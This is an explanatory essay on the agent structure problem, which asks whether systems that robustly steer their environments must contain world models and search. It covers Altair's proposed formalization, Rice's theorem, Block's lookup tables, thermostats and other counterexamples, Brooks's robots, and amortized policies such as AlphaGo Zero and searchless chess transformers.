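Given the size of a trained network, how long it ran and how well it did, anyone could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have. The constant function ε = 1 always works and gives no information. What Altair hopes for is that

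for every n, ε(t, δ, n) → 0 as t → ∞ and δ → 0

In Altair's formula, δ goes to infinity. That is presumably left over from the threshold r, since a growing δ would admit worse and worse policies. Altair warns that the limit might not hold, or might hold only when one of the two quantities changes while the other stays fixed. There may even be policies that perform perfectly in the limit but have no agent structure.

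On open grids the compass rule could be such a policy, since it is short and its gap from the ideal is zero on runs of any length. If struct gives it 0, then ε must be 1 for every t and δ, and the limit fails. Adding grids with walls removes the compass rule from the filtered set. So whether the statement is true depends on whether ENV is varied enough, and no one has defined "varied enough". Altair considers letting the environment class grow in the limit too. This might rule out lookup tables even without a cap on length, because a finite table has no rows for new environments.

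### Why Altair does not call it a conjecture

Altair won't call this a conjecture, because a conjecture must be either true or false, and he has specified only the types of each function's inputs and outputs. The function struct is probably the hardest to define. One option is to fix a reference agent A and count the bits of instructions needed to turn A into π, with fewer bits meaning more agent structure. But the instructions can discard A and write out a new program, so the compass rule is never much more than 800 bits from A, while a real searcher with a large and detailed world model could be much farther away.

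Altair lists other forms a theorem might take. One is only that policies with better-than-average performance have more than zero agent structure. That would be a modest result, but it isn't obviously true, because if most marked squares lie to the north, a robot that always goes north beats the average policy. At the other extreme, the theorem might be that the only optimal policy is the one with agent structure. This can't be true of programs, since you can take an optimal program, add a line of code that does nothing, and get another optimal program. Treating all programs with the same behavior as one policy would fix that, but it would also erase the distinction between behavior and structure.

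Another possible theorem is that good policies end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in. This version leaves out search and objectives, and it is the closest to what researchers have since proved. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that agents with low average regret must have world models and belief-like memory. The remaining form on Altair's list is a negative result, that agent structure might be formally undecidable.

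He wants a theorem rather than just a good definition because a theorem could give people a reason to accept the definition. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and many people took that as a strong reason to adopt it. If an intuitive standard of robust performance implied one particular structure, researchers would have a similar reason to call that structure an agent.

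### Rewritten programs and Rice's theorem

A programmer could merge the searching program's map with its search code and scatter the map across memory in a private encoding, without changing any of the program's moves. Since any program can be disguised this way, not every system with agent-like behavior has a recognizable world model and search process. At most, such systems usually have them, so Kwa and Wentworth's conclusion has to be probabilistic.

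Altair's inequality, however, covers every policy in the filtered set, so a single exception would break it. Flint's tangled planner, which never stores a world model, looks like such an exception. It is not much longer than an ordinary planner, and its extra computation doesn't exclude it because Altair's filter limits only length. If struct gives the tangled planner a low score, ε can't go to zero for any n large enough to admit it. Altair could avoid this by defining struct so that the tangled planner scores high, by limiting computation, or by claiming only that most of the remaining policies have agent structure.

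A more general objection rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as reaching the marked square on every grid. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. If an algorithm could do this for the marked-square property, it could also be used to determine whether any program P eventually stops. One could build a robot controller that runs P, ignores the result, and then runs the searching program. The robot would reach the marked square on every grid exactly when P stops, so testing the controller for the property would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

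One of Garrabrant's formulations asks whether some class of agent-like architectures can be specified equally well by behavior or by the form of the code. If a computer could check the form, and the form coincided exactly with some behavior, then checking the form would decide whether a program has that behavior, which Rice's theorem rules out. Garrabrant thinks a probabilistic claim that also considers the program's causal history might avoid this problem. A one-way claim also avoids it, because agent-like behavior could require a certain architecture even if some programs with that architecture lack the behavior.

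In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth expects people to try to disprove the conjecture by modeling the system and its environment as arbitrary programs and invoking Rice's theorem. He wouldn't find this persuasive, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs, and the theorem applies only if the claim is phrased in a rather specific way. The controller above supports his view, since nobody would train a robot that runs an unrelated program, possibly forever, before its first move. If the robot has a time limit for each move and the grids are finite, an observer can in principle run it on all of them and see what it does. Even if agent structure were undecidable, every good policy might still have it, but no single procedure could confirm this in every case.

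### What would count as an answer

Wentworth gives no credit for proofs of behavioral equivalence, which show only that a system behaves as if it had some internal part. He gives two examples. Coherence theorems show that if an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, an observer can construct a utility function that the choices maximize. The Good Regulator theorem concerns systems that keep some quantity steady. Neither proves that the system uses, or even has, the part in question. *Selection Theorems*, an essay on the research program behind the problem, says that a structural answer would have to include an agent's high-level components and the inputs and outputs that pass between them.

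Wentworth accepts a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, as long as the framework can represent everyday environments. He therefore rejects environments without hidden state, and frameworks that work only when the environment has few possible states. A room with 300 switches has 2^300 possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a method that has to list them all is useless for ordinary rooms, let alone brains or neural networks. He does accept frameworks that handle quantum mechanics badly.

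A disproof has to meet a higher standard because it must rule out every framework that plausibly applies to the real world. A failure in one framework might come from how someone translated the vague words into mathematics. Wentworth's example of such a result is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel stated it for a particular formal system, but the argument carries over to any system that can express enough arithmetic. A disproof also has to survive realistic restrictions on the environment, such as a limit on how fast information travels and physical laws that are the same at all places and times. Without such restrictions, one can also "prove" that learning is impossible, because if a function on 30-bit inputs can be anything, a billion examples reveal nothing about its value on an input not among them.

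Flint asked whether a single system that steers the world without a model or a search would refute the conjecture. Wentworth replied that it could in principle, but that he wouldn't be surprised to conclude instead that his description of the problem had missed something. For example, the counterexample might work only under very specific conditions, or be very unlikely to arise by chance. Leaving room for such revisions is reasonable when nobody has made the claim precise, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can answer each counterexample with a new condition. Wentworth accepts that a judge would have to decide case by case whether a condition is too restrictive.

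Altair would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof, and Dovetail sees practical value in either result. If the claim is mostly true, tests of a system's behavior put a lower limit on how agentic it is. If it is false, a system can perform reliably in many environments without being an agent, and Dovetail concludes that such systems would be less dangerous. This requires a further assumption about where the danger comes from. A lookup table that steers every environment it covers toward a bad outcome does as much harm there as an agent that takes the same actions. It is safer only to the extent that it fails in other environments.

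## Lookup tables and other systems that hit targets without reasoning

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described the best-known lookup table in philosophy, an imaginary computer that takes the Turing test. In the test, a judge types messages for an hour and tries to tell the machine from a person. Block wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

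A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block's programmers go through them all and keep those in which one party's replies are always sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

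He then extends the idea from talk to action. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many readings, as when a camera turns a scene into a grid of black and white dots, then only finitely many sequences of readings can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a humanlike response to each sequence, and the robot would then act like a person in every situation. Philosophers and programmers call this a giant lookup table. The grid robot's table of 9,900 moves is a very small lookup table.

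*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, rejects his inference from the machine's internal processes and argues that its linguistic behavior is what shows it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is a poor example of identical behavior with different structure. This objection doesn't affect the small grid table, which makes the same moves as the searching program on every open grid.

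### How large the tables get

Suppose that a robot's sensors give one of 4 observations at each step. A table with a row for every history of up to T steps has

4 + 4² + … + 4^T = (4^(T+1) − 4) / 3

rows. For 10 steps that is 1,398,100 rows, and for 30 steps it is about 1.5 × 10^18. If each row stores one of four moves in 2 bits, the first table takes about 350 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, and the second about 380 petabytes. The rows don't need to list the robot's own earlier moves, because the table and the observations determine them.

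Conversation tables are far larger. Block supposes that 10^15 of an estimated 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences are meaningful. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. He also describes a table that stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's remarks multiply the branches. If the judge types half of the sentences, this table has about 10^750 branches. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to common words, a few invented ones and some punctuation, and still calculates about 3 × 10^367 possible messages at a single turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful.

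These counts assume that every history can occur. If the grids and the policy are both deterministic, a grid with a fixed starting square produces exactly one history. A table for 1,000 such grids and 30 steps needs at most 30,000 rows. The robot's table needs all 1.5 × 10^18 rows only if the environments are varied or random enough to produce every sequence of observations.

### The reply from physics

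The obvious reply to Block is that his machine can't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson examines this reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He assumes, generously, that one person needs at most 10^20 bits of conversation to be convinced that another is conscious. A table of all such conversations is finite, so no limit on what is computable prevents a computer from passing the Turing test, but the table would not fit in the observable universe.

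Some philosophers had already used this point against John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. They replied that Searle's argument leads people to picture something as simple as a table. In their view, a program compact enough to exist would need representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and other "internal furniture", because nobody could otherwise explain its compactness. This is close to the inference at issue in the agent structure problem. Aaronson finds the philosophers' argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. He also discusses the opposite speculation, that any program able to pass the test must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and thinks nobody could currently prove this even if it were true. Language models, which hold long conversations and fit on a few disks,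 have since made it hard to believe.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough against his opponents, who were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. It is much weaker against Kwa and Wentworth, whose conjecture is about what systems are likely to contain. Altair's cap on description length also gives a formal reason to exclude the table because of its size.

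But the reply from physics does not rule out small tables, and any cheap controller can hold the one for 10 steps. It also does not rule out machines that are partly tables. Block suggests combining a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line imitation of a psychiatrist, which picks out key words such as "father" and returns stock responses. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table much without serious research on language and knowledge. One of his examples is a judge who gives a name and later asks the machine to repeat it. A table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, while a program can keep the name in a single storage location and use one set. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a table replaces computation with memory. The program with the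 storage location needs less memory but has to compute more of its answer. The location is also a small piece of structure, since overwriting it would make the machine repeat a different name. A programmer could keep replacing rows with structure in this way, and the argument from size does not show at what stage, if any, the program would have to contain a search.

### The reply from new environments

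Another reply is that tables fail when the range of environments grows. A trillion rows would cover less than one in a million of the possible 30-step histories in the example above.

Block considers a version of this objection, that judges should vary the length of the test so the programmers can't prepare for it. He answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. He accepts a more careful version, that a person with unlimited memory who never got bored or died could presumably go on forever, while the table would still run out. But he argues that this comparison depends on separating a system's language mechanisms from its memory and motives, which a purely behavioral theory can't do. Researchers on agent structure can make the comparison because they have no reason to avoid looking inside the system. Given more memory, the grid robot's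 search program can handle a 100 by 100 grid with the same code, but extra memory doesn't help the table until someone writes more rows.

Any given lookup table eventually fails as the class of environments grows. But for any finite set of tests, some table passes them all, so the conjecture can't be about success on a finite list of environments unless something else limits the policy. A search program with fixed memory also fails on large enough grids, so the reply to the lookup-table objection has to compare how quickly the two fail as the grids grow.

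Block also describes a computer that stores the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and calculates how they move. It might run for a decade with the same apparatus that it needs for an hour, so longer runs wouldn't rule it out. He thinks this machine is arguably not intelligent either, because it calculates trajectories rather than thinking. But it probably does have agent structure. If the person's brain contains a world model, the simulated brain contains a copy, and an experimenter could alter the copy and watch the behavior change.

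### The reply from causal history

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks where the table came from. The essay is about consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to agency. A table that reproduces human conversation is extremely improbable, so something must explain why it exists instead of a table of gibberish. The obvious explanation is that someone computed its entries from a model of a human brain. The table is then like a cellphone, which can transmit a speech about consciousness because a conscious person is on the other end.

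On the open 10 by 10 grid, only one of the four moves starts a shortest route in 1,800 of the table's rows, and two do in the other 8,100. A table of random moves therefore has a 1 in 2^11,700 chance of being right in every row. If someone claims to have taken a good table from a bin of random ones, Yudkowsky looks for the source of the improbability in whatever picked it out. If a philosopher simply stipulates that the choice was lucky, Yudkowsky says the stipulation is the source. He concedes that a table really drawn by pure chance would not be conscious.

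McDermott also treats a handwritten table as a kind of telephone to its writers. In his thought experiment, an actor secretly types the machine's replies. A crowd of actors could instead stay one message ahead by preparing a reply to everything the judge might type next, then two messages ahead, and so on until they have prepared the entire hour before the judge sits down. The actors are cheating at the start, and McDermott finds no stage at which the cheating stops. He therefore asks what would follow if a computer had produced the table by mechanically rewriting a program that models a person. A program that runs for a limited time passes through finitely many states, and the table has one position for each state that a conversation could lead to. McDermott concludes that the table could be as intelligent as the program. The correspondence shows that the program's states can in some sense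 be decoded from the table, but the decoder may have to redo all the program's computation.

Block denies that a machine's history determines whether it is intelligent. He says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would be just as elementary. Garrabrant's version of the conjecture is compatible with this because it allows the agent-like architecture to lie outside the machine. But that makes the conjecture much less useful for inferring a machine's internals from its behavior, since the robot itself contains only rows. The process that filled the table need not have involved search either, because the compass rule could have written all 9,900 rows. A person presumably wrote the compass rule, but evolution produced the person, so the reply depends on whether evolution counts as agent-like.

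### Thermostats, wasps and bombs

Many simpler things bring about similar outcomes from a wide range of starting points. Some of these examples come from a discussion of Wentworth's essay, where Flint and other readers looked for counterexamples to the conjecture.

In an open 5 by 5 room with the marked square in the middle, the wall-following robot circles the 16 squares along the walls forever. Requiring robustness excludes this robot, and the exclusion is principled because ordinary buildings contain open rooms. A robot that moves at random is harder to exclude because it reaches the marked square with probability 1 in every finite maze that has a route. But on the open 10 by 10 grid, it takes more than 500 moves on average to get from one corner to the opposite one, while the shortest route takes 18. A definition of agent-like behavior therefore also needs a limit on time or regret.

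A thermostat adjusts to different starting temperatures and corrects for an open window. It fails if someone holds a candle to its sensor or, in Ruthenis's example, if a hostile civilization sets out to cool the room. But a person couldn't keep the room warm against a hostile civilization either. Requiring robustness is reasonable, but someone has to choose how much to require in order to exclude thermostats and include people.

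An experimenter can make a *Sphex* wasp keep repeating its fixed routine, even when the routine no longer serves any purpose, by restoring the stimulus that triggers it. A robustness requirement excludes both the individual wasp and a lookup table with missing rows, because both fail in situations they have no suitable response for. The requirement doesn't exclude the process that shaped the wasp's routine.

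A nuclear bomb reliably changes distant objects whatever state they are in. The conjecture's premise excludes it, because rubble can be arranged in vastly more ways than buildings can, so the bomb doesn't steer the world into a small part of its state space. A reader of Wentworth's essay gave another reason to exclude it, that a bomb does the same thing wherever it is, and suggested requiring actions that are specific to the starting situation. This requirement makes more sense as a condition on the environments, that no single sequence of actions succeeds in all of them. As a condition on the system, it would also exclude a planner that worked out that one action succeeds everywhere and so took that action every time.

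Black holes also came up in the discussion, since they pull nearby matter into a small region and consist mostly of vacuum. Requiring robustness doesn't exclude them, because nothing that falls in gets out. Requiring a response to the starting situation may not exclude them either, because a black hole's pull on an object depends on where the object is, just as a thermostat's switch depends on the temperature. A better reason to exclude them is again the size of the final state. Physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, which means that the final state is a large part of the state space when they count microscopic arrangements. But an observer who records only positions would still see matter being steered into a small region, so the exclusion depends on which variables the observer counts.

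In Flint's example of a timed software exploit, someone discovers a flaw in a widely used operating system and sets a computer to wait 24 hours and then take over many other machines. From outside, the computer seems to be steering the internet, although it has no world model and makes no plans. It is not robust over months, because engineers will fix the flaw and the program won't look for another, but it may be robust for one night. A reader tried to exclude the exploit by arguing that almost no initial states of a computer include a working one, so the programmer, who has a world model, must be part of the system. Flint answered that almost no arrangements of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen include a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a human being. If simpler things are more likely to arise, the exploit is more likely to arise without a programmer than with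 one. The reader's argument works only if the probabilities describe how such programs actually arise, and nobody has supplied that distribution.

A pathogen steers a population toward coughing. If it doesn't evolve, immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines, so it is not robust over a long enough period. If it does evolve, natural selection is doing the steering, and none of the three conditions clearly excludes natural selection. It produces surviving organisms in both deserts and oceans, with different organisms in each, and nothing agent-like came before it. So it is either a counterexample or has agent structure itself. Genomes carry information about past environments, and selection tries variants and keeps the ones that work. But it tests them in the world instead of predicting the results, and it takes no goal as input, so it doesn't fit Wentworth's definitions. Garrabrant wants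 a definition that includes it. Natural selection is the claim's most important natural test case, and whether it is a counterexample depends on the definition, which people have so far chosen by judgment.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that competent behavior doesn't need an internal model. He supported this with mobile robots that he and his colleagues had built, which ran without supervision in ordinary offices. The robots had several simple layers running at the same time, each connecting sensors to motors, and no central system that received descriptions from the senses and sent commands to the motors. A grid robot built this way might have one layer that turns away from walls, another that wanders, and a third that takes over and drives toward the marked square when the camera detects it.

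One of the real robots was Herbert, which collected soda cans. *"Herbert" the Collection Machine*, a page on the robot's history, describes an arm, a laser range scanner and a set of slow 8-bit processors, which together let it see in three dimensions while it moved around and handled objects. A text in the archive of the festival Ars Electronica (1993) lists others, including six-legged walkers for rough terrain and robots that gave visitors crude tours of the laboratory. According to this text, perception, planning and reasoning emerge from the network of layers. An observer may be able to infer a plan from the robot's behavior, but its structure has no distinct part that makes plans.

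The layered robot is better evidence against the conjecture than the wall-follower, because offices are everyday environments and people keep changing them. But this evidence covers a limited kind of task. A layered robot does well when its current sensor readings are enough to determine a good next move, as they often are when a can is in view. Kwa and Wentworth's premise, however, is about steering things that are far away. Even within one building, a robot in a blank corridor may need at least one stored bit about what it passed earlier. A designer could add that bit to a layer without giving the robot a world model, since a bit that means "turn left next time" contains no prediction of what turning left will do.

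## Policies that store the results of planning

Brooks's robots did well on tasks that need little planning. A policy can also do well on tasks that need a lot of planning, without planning as it acts, if something else did the planning beforehand. The grid robot's table of 9,900 moves is such a policy if a search program filled it in. A neural network trained on the search program's moves is another, and it will also produce moves for grids that the program never searched.

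In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, Beren Millidge separates these two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer works out its answer on the spot. Faced with a state s, it compares the actions open to it and takes the best:

a(s) = argmax over a of U(s, a)

where U(s, a) is an estimate of how well things will go after action a. An amortized optimizer starts from a collection of states s paired with good actions a*, and fits a function f with parameters φ to those pairs:

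φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(a*, f_φ(s)) ]

Here L measures how far the function's answer is from the good action, and E averages over the collection. When a new state comes up, the policy just computes f_φ*(s). (Millidge writes the formulas for a problem in statistics; a reader suggested something closer to this version.)

The word "amortized" comes from spreading a cost over many uses. Suppose collecting the data and training the network take as much computation as a million searches, and each answer from the network then takes a hundredth as much as a search. After about 1.01 million moves, the network has used less computation in total than searching on every move would have. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the post, treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. This fits the strongest game-playing programs, which mix both.

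Amortized policies are a more serious threat to the conjecture than lookup tables. The physical objection to lookup tables doesn't apply to them, because they fit on ordinary computers. They don't necessarily fail in new environments either, because a trained network gives sensible answers in many states that were not in its data. Millidge points out that almost all of current machine learning is amortized. One reader took the main claim of Millidge's post to be that agent-like behavior does not imply agent-like internals.

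### Training a network to imitate its own search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, shows how a network can come to store the results of planning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes a board position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a and a value v that estimates who will win. The program began with random parameters and learned only from games against itself.

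Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations, 1,600 per move in the first training run. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At each position on the way, it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts how often simulations have tried the move. The bonus steers early simulations toward moves to which the network assigns a high p. It shrinks as simulations accumulate, so the choice gradually depends more on Q. At the end of the simulation, the network evaluates the new position once, and the program updates Q and N along the path.

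When the simulations are done, the program turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favors the most visited move. These are usually much better than the network's own. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and the last term discourages large parameters.

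Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. The search finds that A loses a group of stones a few turns later, and it ends with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B. With τ = 1, π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The middle term of the loss is then 0.99, and it reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities equal the search's. Gradient descent therefore raises the network's probability for B. The next search starts from this better network and produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. Each target contains the probabilities of A and B but not the lines of play that the search examined to get them.

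After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, Silver and colleagues compared the full program with its bare network, which simply played its most probable move. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the bare network had a rating of 3,055. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1, though checking that figure would take too many games to be practical.

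The bare network was still strong for a system with no search loop, though much weaker than the search that trained it. It was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015, so it would be expected to win more than a third of their games.

### Chess without a search loop

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

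They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, usually around 30, and plays the move with the highest. It compares options as it plays but never works out what the opponent might do next, so in this respect it lies slightly toward the direct end of the spectrum.

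Memorization can't explain the results. The largest network solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles in the test, though only 1.33% of them began from a position in the training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right. The network is also much smaller than its training data. Each estimate in the data falls into one of 128 bins, which takes 7 bits to record, so the estimates alone take up about 107 billion bits. The network takes up about 8.6 billion at 32 bits per parameter.

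In fast games on Lichess, this player earned a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings from their own tournament, which can't be compared directly with those from Lichess, show what search adds:

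| System | Best version without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, and the Stockfish setting that taught it | 2,299 | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The gap is between 412 and 478 Elo points in each row, although the systems differ in their training and in the information they receive. A player 412 Elo points behind should score about 9 points in 100 games. Larger networks played better, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether even larger ones would close the gap.

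Stored results can lack the information needed to finish a won game. The network put every forced win, however long, in the same top bin. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves or in five, and it had no reason to prefer either. It also had no memory of its previous plan, so it might start on a different one the next turn, and it sometimes drew or lost games that it should have won. To fix this, Stockfish chose the move when all of the top five moves looked more than 99% certain to win. The player on Lichess therefore did use some search, but only in positions that it had already practically won.

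### A fixed number of steps

A standard network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The units within a layer compute in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before, so a network with sixteen layers can do only sixteen rounds of computation, however hard the position is. A search program can run for more rounds when the position is harder.

For example, walls on the grid robot's 10 by 10 grid can form a winding corridor of 54 squares, so that the route from one end to the other takes 53 moves. Breadth-first search extends its frontier by one square per round, so a network that ran one round per layer would need 53 layers. A wider network that keeps track of all 10,000 pairs of squares could use a shortcut that needs only six layers. The first layer works out which pairs are within two moves of each other, the second combines these results to cover four moves,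 and the sixth covers 64. Computer scientists suspect that some problems a step-by-step program solves quickly have no such shortcut, but they have not proved it.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping its parameter count the same. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They note that a transformer may learn to spread a repeated computation, such as search, across its layers. These results are compatible with that, but deeper networks could also just be better at recognizing patterns.

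Two papers from 2026 prove that some tasks can't be amortized into a fast policy of limited size. Both represent policies as Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape, and both cap the length of the program. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compare policies that can run for time proportional to t(n) on states n bits long with policies whose time limit grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). They construct a task on which some policy in the first group is optimal, while every policy in the second does arbitrarily worse.

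Each state in the construction contains the code of a program, and the correct action is the opposite of what that program would do in that state. A policy that is too fast fails on the states that contain its own code, and the penalty for a wrong answer can be made arbitrarily large. The penalty has to be very large because, with a cap of K bits, the proof guarantees a failure only with probability 1/(2^(K+1) − 2). If K is 8,000, the penalty must be around 2^8,001 points to lower the policy's average score by one point.

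A companion theorem addresses the worry about tables more directly. Its task has finitely many training problems, so a fast policy can store the answers and match the best policy on all of them, but it fails on infinitely many longer problems. The stored answers must fit under the cap, so the training problems have to be short.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) adapts this argument to policies that can spend more time on some states than on others. Each task lasts one move. A state is a bit b followed by a string x of n bits, and the policy must answer 0 or 1. If b = 0, the state is easy and the right answer is 0. If b = 1, the state is hard, and the policy has to check whether x encodes a program that outputs an answer on this same state within n² steps. If it does, the right answer is the opposite of that output. Otherwise, the right answer is 0. Hard states occur with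 probability 1/q(n), where q(n) is at least n² and is an upper limit on the time needed to solve one.

An adaptive policy reads b, stops at once if the state is easy, and otherwise does the long computation. With cn steps for an easy state, its average cost is at most

(1 − 1/q(n)) · cn + (1/q(n)) · q(n) ≤ cn + 1

Suppose an optimal policy always uses the same number of steps on states of a given length n, and that number is at most n². One of the hard states contains this policy's own code. The policy answers within the limit there, so the right answer is the opposite of the one it gives. That state has positive probability, so the policy isn't optimal. An optimal policy whose running time depends only on the state's length must therefore use more than n² steps on every state, including the easy ones. The ratio of its running time to the adaptive policy's is at least n²/(cn + 1), which grows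 without limit.

The theorem concerns the resources that perfect play requires. It does not rule out perfect play with a fixed running time, and Rusch and colleagues construct an optimal policy of this kind. The proof also applies only to exactly optimal policies. A program that ignores its input and always answers 0 is wrong with probability at most 1/q(n). With a cap of 8,000 bits, the proof needs n to be at least 16,001, and this program would then be wrong in fewer than one in 256 million states. The difference would hardly show in a test of average performance, so the theorem does not support the idea that nearly optimal behavior requires long computation.

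It is also unclear how well either proof applies to neural networks. A Turing machine does one operation at a time, while a network layer does millions in parallel, and Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that circuits would be a better model. With no size limit, even a shallow network can store the right answer to every input of a fixed length, so any claim that something can't be amortized must assume a limit on size.

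The experiments in the two papers use more ordinary tasks. Rusch and colleagues trained a network that applies one small block of layers repeatedly, up to 16 times, and stops when its choice of action settles. They tested it on Boxoban, a version of the puzzle Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The looped network solved about twice as many puzzles as a network that had 16 different blocks and 16 times as many parameters. In the puzzles it solved, it used about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. On 20 simulated robot tasks, most of which need less planning, the two networks did about equally well.

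Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to read the best future pushes from the looped network's internal state. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% on the next push, but only from 27% to 30% on the sixteenth push ahead. The probes can therefore decode some form of plan, and it improves with more loops. The researchers did not alter the decoded plan to see whether the moves changed, so it is unclear whether the network uses it.

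The larger network could have matched the looped one exactly if all 16 of its blocks had the same parameters, so its poorer results must come from the parameters that training found. Ghugare and colleagues saw something similar with a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors. A network that repeated one block ten times solved 72% of the training problems on a 4 by 4 board, while a deep network with about five times as many parameters solved less than 1%.

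They also tested whether the extra steps help a network collect better data or make better use of it. A five-step network learned well from data that a one-step network had gathered while playing badly. But a one-step network that learned from a five-step network's data did worse than if it had gathered its own. The planning may not have fit into a single pass, but learning from another player's data is also difficult, and the researchers don't separate the two explanations.

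### Whether the search disappears or moves

Kwa and Wentworth ask what is inside the system, and on that reading amortization refutes the conjecture if the chess network is only a large collection of learned rules of thumb. The network would then steer an enormous variety of positions toward checkmate with no search inside, which would make it a better counterexample than any table. But chess is a narrow test, because almost nothing is hidden and the rules never change, while the conjecture is about systems that steer ordinary, partly hidden environments. The network also performs well below the engine that trained it.

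On the other reading, the search happened during training. Stockfish spent years of search labeling the chess positions, and AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its 29 million training games. Garrabrant's version of the conjecture allows for this, as it does for lookup tables, but then it does little to help us work out what the trained system contains. Training also doesn't always involve a planner. Many learning methods try actions and make the rewarded ones more likely, which is search only in the broad sense that includes evolution.

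In unfamiliar situations, a direct optimizer with enough computing time can arrive at behavior unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized policy depends on how well its training carries over. Millidge concludes that amortized systems are less prone to sudden jumps in ability and probably safer. Several readers were not convinced. One objected that progress on familiar data is weak evidence of how a network behaves on unfamiliar data, and another that people can simply build a planner around an amortized model. AlphaGo Zero combines the two this way, and a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is a step in the same direction, because each new word gives it another pass through its layers.

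Both readings also assume that the trained network doesn't search. "Without search" describes only the program that calls the chess network, so the network itself might still search internally. Millidge thought that a fixed number of layers makes a powerful internal optimizer hard to build, but was quite uncertain about this. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something like search inside them. Another reader answered that rules of thumb might be enough with so much training. A network's playing strength can't show whether it searches or uses rules of thumb, but researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside some chess and Sokoban networks.

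## The argument that short general policies must search

The main theoretical reason to expect search inside a trained network is that it may save space. A policy that handles many tasks needs either a separate method for each task or one general method that it can reuse. If training favors compact policies, it should favor the general method, and the obvious general method is search.

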